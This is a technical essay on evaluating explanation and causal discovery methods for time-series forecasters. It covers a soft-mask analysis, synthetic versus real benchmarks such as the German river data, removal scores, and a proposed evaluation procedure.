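
For all four networks, Kurochkin's mask missed one input of X4, presumably X2, the series in the denominator. Examining the mask's penalties can show whether they favored dropping X2.

If a network had learned the equation perfectly, dropping X2 would change its forecast by a mean absolute value of 0.019, far more than the soft mask's penalty of 0.0005 for keeping X2. If the mask were judged against the actual values of X4, noise would hide much of this change, and the mean absolute error would rise only from about 0.080 to 0.083. That increase is still six times the penalty.

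There is even less reason to drop X2 in the search for a cut-off, where the penalty is only 0.00001 per input. Keeping all 1,620 inputs would add a penalty of 0.016, less than the 0.019 from losing X2. If the search tried low enough cut-offs, it should have ended with X2 in the list, even if that meant including many false entries.

This suggests that the networks never learned to use the denominator. Even if a network had learned only a twentieth of its effect, dropping X2 would have raised the loss by about twice the soft mask's penalty. Kurochkin likewise says that finding dependencies depends on how well the network generalises.

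The calculation does not prove it, however. It shows which mask has the lowest loss, but not whether 20 fitting steps are enough to reach it. The signal for keeping X3 is about ten times as strong as the signal for keeping X2, so the fitting may have ended after the mask included X3 but before it included X2. The wide margin also depends on using absolute error. With squared error, dropping X2 raises the loss by only 0.0009, less than twice the soft mask's penalty. Finally, X0 and X1 account for about five-sixths of the variance of X2. A network could in principle reconstruct most of X2 from them, and a correct explanation would then list X0 and X1 instead.

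With the trained networks at hand, the checks would give these results, again as rough estimates:

| Check | If the network uses X2 | If it ignores the denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.0100 at best | 0.0109 at best |
| Error after retraining without X2 | Rises, to about 0.0109 or less | Stays the same |
| Average change when X2 at lag 40 gets a new value | About 0.03 | 0 |

The difference of 0.0009 in the first row is small but measurable, because with 20,000 test steps the error has a standard error of about 0.0001. Comparing the forecasts with X4 before the noise was added makes the difference clearer, because the best possible errors are then 0 and 0.0009. The rise after retraining could be much smaller than the table suggests if the new network reconstructs X2 from X0 and X1. Changing X2 is therefore the best of the three checks, and it requires no new training.

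Running the mask on the hand-written function X3 ÷ (20 + X2), with the same penalties and 20 steps, tests it without a network. If it misses X2 even there, the mask procedure is at fault, and Kurochkin's result doesn't show whether the networks learned the denominator. If it keeps both inputs, the networks become the much more likely cause.

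## What a score on synthetic data says about real data

Someone explaining a forecaster of real sensor readings cannot look up the equations or rerun a generator, so they have to rely on how well the explanation method did on series that other people generated. A good score on those series is a reason to try the method, but it applies to the real data only to the extent that they behave like the generated series.

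### What generated series usually lack

Most generators keep every lag fixed. In a river, the lag between two gauges changes because water flows faster when there is more of it. Suppose a rise in water level takes 20 hours to travel from one gauge to the next in a dry month and 10 hours in a wet one. With a reading every 15 minutes, the lag ranges from 80 steps down to 40. For a method that assumes one fixed lag, the evidence is spread thinly across 41 candidates, so it may report none of them. A dependency can also exist for only part of the time, as when a radiator warms a room in January but is off in July.

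Many generated series lack hidden common causes, so tests on them cannot reveal whether a causal discovery method mistakes a shared cause for a direct link. For example, when rain falls on two neighbouring valleys, the river that rises sooner helps to predict the other. If the data omit rainfall, the method may report that one river affects the other when it does not.

Real series also have gaps, which many methods cannot handle. Dropping every incomplete window rarely solves this, because with 5% of the values missing at random, only about 13% of windows with 40 inputs are complete. Which values are missing also matters. In the benchmark of Ferdous and Gani, the best method for incomplete data had an F1 score of 0.75 when the gaps were random, but 0.62 when the highest values of each series were missing. A real sensor may well fail when values are highest, such as a river gauge in a flood.

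An experimenter chooses the form of the equations behind synthetic data, but nobody knows the form of those behind real data. Ferdous and Gani point out that people who write generators tend to use the kinds of equations common in models at the time. A method and its test may therefore share assumptions, in which case a high score is weak evidence of how well the method works on data that violate them.

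In *TCD-Arena*, Stein, Penzel and colleagues (2026) tested ten causal discovery methods on series that break such assumptions. They used 33 kinds of violation, including hidden causes, nonlinear links and several types of measurement error, in about 30 million runs. The severity of the violations rises in steps, so a user can see whether a method fails with slight measurement error or only with a lot of it. Different methods were sensitive to different violations, and combining several methods could make the results more robust. However, each input in their equations contributes separately, so the test includes no products or quotients of two series.

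### A test on German rivers

*CausalRivers* (Stein, Shadaydeh and colleagues, 2025) is a large test on real series. It contains the discharge, the volume of water that flows past per second, at 666 stations in eastern Germany and 494 in Bavaria, recorded every 15 minutes from 2019 to 2023. The river network serves as the ground truth, because water that passes an upstream station reaches the next one downstream some time later. Stein and colleagues pieced the network together from agency records, remote sensing and Wikipedia pages about individual rivers, and checked every link by hand.

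Causal discovery methods cannot handle hundreds of series at once, so the tests use small groups of connected stations, including all 1,196 connected groups of three in eastern Germany. The table gives the AUROC of some of the methods, where 0.5 is chance:

| Method | Three random stations | Five random stations | Chain of three | Five stations with a hidden common source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
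| CDMI | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Ranking by flow | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Ranking by flow, next larger station only | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| PCMCI | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| DYNOTEARS | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

The linear model predicts each station from the past values of all the stations. CDMI does the same with neural networks, then replaces inputs with artificial ones and examines the errors, so it comes closest to explaining a trained forecaster. It did no better than the linear model. For the last column, Stein and colleagues picked places where a river splits and removed the station above the split, which leaves the stations below with a hidden common cause. Every method in the table except PCMCI did clearly worse on these stations than on five random ones, though the groups also differ in other ways.

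Ranking by flow ignores time and assumes that water runs from every station with a smaller average flow to every station with a larger one, since rivers usually grow downstream. Even with the right order, it cannot reach an AUROC of 1, because in a chain from A to B to C it also marks a link from A to C. Each real link in that chain scores higher than three of the four false links and ties with the fourth, which gives an AUROC of 3.5 ÷ 4, or 0.875. Compared with that maximum, 0.79 is very good. A method can therefore get a respectable score on real data without using the timing, much as sorting by variance does on some generated data.

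DYNOTEARS had an F1 score of 0.99 on the linear data of Ferdous and Gani and an AUROC of 0.50 on three random stations. These metrics are not comparable, but Stein and colleagues also report F1 scores for the stations at the most favourable cut-off, which were 0.62 for DYNOTEARS and 0.83 for the linear model. Marking every link as real would give an F1 score of 0.50, because two of the six possible links are real, so precision is 1/3 and recall is 1.

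The tasks still differ a great deal. Ferdous and Gani required exact lags, which is harder, but they recorded every driver, kept the equations constant and gave every series equally strong noise, as DYNOTEARS assumes. The rivers meet none of these conditions. The drop therefore shows that 0.99 was a poor predictor of performance on the rivers, but not which of the differences caused the lower score.

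Even for river data, the result depends on the place and period tested. For groups of five among 42 stations in the area of a 2024 flood on the Elbe, DYNOTEARS scored 0.79 on all five years of data, 0.80 on the month of the flood and 0.60 on a month with almost no rain. Stein and colleagues suspect that DYNOTEARS needs series with plenty of fresh variation, which rivers in flat country provide less often. Testing only this area would have made the method look much better.

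The scores are also somewhat optimistic. For each method, Stein and colleagues tried several settings, such as time steps from 15 minutes to a day, and reported the result that best matched the river network. A user who didn't know the network could not choose a setting this way.

#### What the river network leaves out

The network records which stations lie on the same stretch of water, but Ruiz, Arana-Catania and colleagues (2026), in *AutoCause*, list shared rainfall, melting snow and reservoir operation as further sources of dependence. A link that a method reports where no channel exists counts as false even when it reflects a real connection. *CovNovBench* (2026) adds that the network gives the direction of an effect but not its size, since rain, changing travel times and unmapped tributaries distort the relationship between two stations.

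The network is even less suitable as ground truth for explanations of a forecaster. A forecaster may sensibly use a station in the next valley as an indicator of rainfall. An explanation that includes this station is then correct, even though the network doesn't link it to the station being forecast. The ground truth also contains no lags, so the test cannot show whether a method gets them right.

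#### Results from 2026

Newer methods do better on the rivers, mainly when they can learn from real examples. *CausalRivers* had already included a network that learns from generated series how to infer links. Further training on Bavarian rivers improved its results in eastern Germany, and it then beat the best other method on half of the types of station group. *Time Series Causal Discovery via Context-Conditioned and Causality-Augmented Pretraining* (2026) develops this approach:

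| Method | Three nearby stations | Five nearby stations | Chain of three | Chain of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New pretrained network | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Linear model | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

Generated data are evidently useful here as training material. But the gain also depends on further training with real data whose links are already known, as they are for Bavaria, and a factory or hospital usually has no such data.

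*SC3D* (2026) reports that DYNOTEARS and two neural methods were much less accurate on groups of 20 stations than on groups of 10.

### Between written equations and real data

Several kinds of test are more realistic than written equations and still have an answer key, but each gives something up.

Semi-synthetic data are generated series that imitate a real dataset. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CausalTime*, start with real series from fields such as medicine, traffic and air quality. They train a neural network to predict each series from the past of all the others and itself, and fit a second model to the noise. Then they choose which links count as real, using either Shapley values or prior knowledge such as the distance between sensors. Setting all other inputs to zero would make the generated series less realistic. Instead, they split each prediction:

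next value = part calculated from the chosen inputs + residual + noise

The residual contains whatever the other inputs contributed and becomes a separate series, so twelve real series give 24 generated ones whose links are known exactly. A classifier checks whether the generated series can be distinguished from the real ones.

Cheng and colleagues say that these links may not be the ones in the real system. Their procedure also assumes that nothing important is hidden and that the relationships do not change, so the synthetic data again lack two of the main difficulties of real data. If the procedure used Shapley values to choose which links to keep, a test of explanation methods may also favour those based on Shapley values.

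Expert knowledge can replace the fitted links. *causalAssembly* (Göbler, Windisch and colleagues, 2023) uses 98 measurements of each of 15,581 parts from an assembly line. Engineers knew the links within each of ten production processes but not those between processes, so the researchers estimated those by regression. They then generated new data that follow the complete set of links exactly, with no hidden causes. The ground truth therefore comes only partly from the engineers, and the data describe separate parts instead of a time series.

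Physical devices avoid the problem of imitation because their noise and sensors are real. Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann (2024), in *The Causal Chambers*, built two computer-controlled laboratories in which researchers can set some variables and measure others. They confirmed the causal model of each device by experiment, and a researcher who doubts a link can change one variable and see what follows. However, the systems are small and well understood, so a method that works on them has not yet been tested against unrecorded influences such as a rainstorm.

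An experimenter could also plant a dependency in a real recording. *TCD-Arena* comes close to this by adding real series to generated ones as measurement noise, at a strength the user chooses. To do it the other way round, one would take a real series Y, generate a series A of random numbers and add A to Y with a delay:

new Y(t) = Y(t) + A(t − 30)

This measures recall for the added input under realistic conditions. It cannot measure precision for the original inputs, because nobody knows which of those matter. Even the key for A needs care. Suppose each value of the original Y is 0.9 times the last one plus noise. Then

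new Y(t) = 0.9 × new Y(t − 1) + A(t − 30) − 0.9 × A(t − 31) + noise

The best forecaster uses A at lag 31 as well as lag 30, because it has to subtract what A added to yesterday's value. An explanation that reports both lags is right, even though the experimenter planted only lag 30. In a real recording the pattern of extra lags is unknown, so it is safer to score whether the method finds A than whether it finds the exact lag.

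### Removing the inputs marked important

A common form of the removal test for real data compares the effect of removing the highest-ranked inputs with the effect of removing the lowest-ranked ones:

removal score = average of (confidence after removing the least important inputs − confidence after removing the most important inputs)

If a classifier's confidence falls to 0.40 in one case and stays at 0.93 in the other, the difference is 0.53. A score near zero means the ranking is no better than chance.

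Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, checked whether this score agrees with a known answer. They generated eight datasets of univariate series, each 150 steps long. Each series contained a level shift, a pulse, a sine wave or a trend at a random position. In class 1, the pattern was either twice as strong or twice as long as in class 0. They trained two types of neural network and explained them with gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion.

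When they compared the explanations with the planted stretch, class 1 had the better explanations in seven of the eight datasets. The removal score favoured class 0 in six of the eight. For individual series, the correlation between the two measures ranged from −0.18 to 0.29. One combination, a sine wave explained by occlusion on one of the networks, shows how far apart they can be:

| Measure | Weak wave (class 0) | Strong wave (class 1) |
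|---|---|---|
| Match with the planted stretch | 0.31 | 0.68 |
| Removal score, using zeros | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| Removal score, using random noise | 0.33 | 0.23 |

One possible reason is that a classifier has to choose a class even when a series has no pattern left. Suppose it gives such a series an 80% chance of being in class 1. Removing the whole pattern then lowers its confidence in the correct class from 100% to 80% for a class 1 series, and from 100% to 20% for a class 0 series. Class 0 gets the higher removal score even if the explanations for both classes are perfect.

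The disagreement does not prove that the removal score is at fault. As Baer and colleagues acknowledge, a network may recognise a level shift by its edges alone, and an explanation that marks only those edges matches the planted stretch poorly. Their series were also very simple. The experiment does rule out using the removal score to judge whether an explanation has found the planted pattern, as researchers tend to do when they have no ground truth.

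Removal can also produce inputs unlike the training data. In *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*, Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2023) address this by corrupting a random share of each training batch, so that the model has seen similar series before the test. This requires control over training, so it cannot help with a finished forecaster from a supplier. A model trained this way may also rely on different inputs from one trained normally.

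#### A score that removes nothing

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, raise a more basic objection. Many explanation methods change inputs and watch the output, and removal scores do the same, so a score can simply favour the method that makes the same kind of change. They propose an alternative called AXE for tables of data:

1. Take the few inputs that the explanation ranks highest for one case.
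2. Find the real cases most similar to it on those inputs alone.
3. Predict the model's output from its outputs for these neighbours.
4. Repeat for all cases and report how often the prediction is correct.

If the explanation picked the right inputs, cases with similar values for those inputs should have the same output. AXE never runs the model on artificial cases. One experiment used models that decided by a protected attribute, such as sex, but were built to make common explanation tools attribute the decisions to a harmless input. AXE scored the correct explanation above the false one in all ten comparisons. Two scores based on removing inputs failed in half of their comparisons.

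Time series would be a harder test for AXE because neighbouring lags often contain almost the same information. If a forecaster uses lag 3 of a smooth series, lag 4 predicts its output nearly as well, so AXE would give similar scores to an explanation that names lag 3 and one that names lag 4. AXE also has to be applied to enough inputs at once, because when the output depends on the product of two inputs, either one alone may predict nothing.

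### The case against some synthetic benchmarks

In *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Classification*, Serramazza and colleagues advise against using a popular synthetic dataset, which they took from Ismail and colleagues' benchmark. Each example had 20 series of 100 steps, and the two classes differed by a constant in a fixed block that made up 5% of the cells.

Serramazza and colleagues included a ridge classifier, a linear model that treats the cells as an unordered list, so shuffling the time steps in the same way for every example would make no difference to it. It classified all three generated datasets perfectly, and its weights identified the block perfectly in two and almost perfectly in the third. More elaborate classifiers and explanation methods did worse. The researchers concluded that such data do not test anything specific to time series. Turbé and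 colleagues also object to constant shifts, and designed data in which a model has to learn how values follow one another.

On two real datasets of people exercising, the ranking turned over. The ridge classifier was right only 44% and 61% of the time, and its explanations came last in a removal test based on three other classifiers. The removal test had problems of its own, however. The scores are on a scale from 0 for the worst method to 1 for the best:

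| Explanation | Jumps | Weight lifting |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP (Shapley values) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Random importances | 0.99 | 0.07 |
| dCAM | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Ridge weights | 0.00 | 0.00 |

On the jumps, random importances did almost as well as the best method, so the test could not identify a good explanation there. Without the random importances for comparison, SHAP would have looked clearly best on both datasets.

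For the weight-lifting data, Serramazza and colleagues also trained a classifier on each body part separately. The elbows gave the highest accuracy, about 60%, and the hips the lowest, below 40%, as experts expected. SHAP also ranked the hips last, while dCAM ranked them first. This check takes little computation and doesn't require removing any data, but it would miss a series that matters only in combination with another.

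Ferdous and Gani defend generated data by arguing that only such data allow exact scoring. They recommend using the scores to diagnose what a method can and cannot do, and also testing the method on real data.

The two positions are compatible because the objection is to a constant shift in a fixed block, not to generated data in general. But the objection also applies to linear equations with fixed lags. These put the answer in fixed cells of the input window, and a linear regression that ignores the order of the cells can find them. A linear model was also among the best on the river data. Every comparison, on generated or real data, should therefore include a simple linear method. If the elaborate method does not beat it on generated data, either the test is too easy or the method is not worth its extra complexity.

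### A procedure for real data

The generated series should have the same number of variables, length and time step as the real ones, similar correlations between neighbouring values, and gaps in similar places. Their dependencies should occur at physically possible lags, and the noise should be adjusted until the forecaster explains about as much of the variance as it does on the real series. A classifier can then be trained to distinguish real windows from generated ones, as in *CausalTime*. If it distinguishes them easily, the next step is to find the property that makes the generated series recognisable.

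Some properties of the real data cannot be matched because nobody knows them, especially the form of the equations and the strength of hidden drivers. It is best to generate several synthetic versions that vary these properties and report each score separately. If a method has a recall of 0.9 without a hidden driver and 0.4 with a strong one, the average of 0.65 describes neither situation. It is also best to choose the settings and the cut-off on these series and not change them afterwards.

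The next step is to train several forecasters on the real data from different starting values and compare their explanations, because these can vary with the starting values. In Kurochkin's trial with the house temperatures, three sets of starting values gave three different maps. The comparison should include only forecasters with a similar error and report how many of them rely on each input. Suppose a window has 1,620 cells and each false dependency turns up in 10% of runs, independently of the others. A single run then gives about 162 false dependencies. Requiring a dependency to appear in at least four of five runs leaves fewer than one on average. A real dependency that turns up in 80% of runs passes this filter 74% of the time, so recall falls only slightly.

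Agreement between methods filters out chance errors but not errors the methods share, such as those caused by a hidden rainstorm. Ruiz and colleagues compared four causal discovery methods. On generated data, links that most of the methods agreed on were correct more often than links that only one reported. This was not true when the links were judged against the river network. Gaps in that network may be part of the reason, but agreement alone is not enough to call a link causal.

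Finally, it helps to explain single time points and keep the results separate, because averages can hide differences between them. Rawal and colleagues argue that an explanation should depend on the case it explains, since a model may behave differently in different parts of the data. For example, the travel time between the two gauges varies from 40 to 80 steps. If an explanation gives the upstream gauge an importance of 1 at the correct lag in every window, and the travel times are evenly spread, the average map shows 0.024 at each of the 41 lags. A minor input with an importance of 0.05 at a fixed lag would rank above all of them.

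An explanation of a single window can still miss a dependency, so it is best to explain many windows and count those in which each series matters at any lag. In this example, the upstream gauge would matter in all of them. Sorting the windows by water level would show the lag getting shorter as the river rises, which an engineer can check against the known speed of the water.
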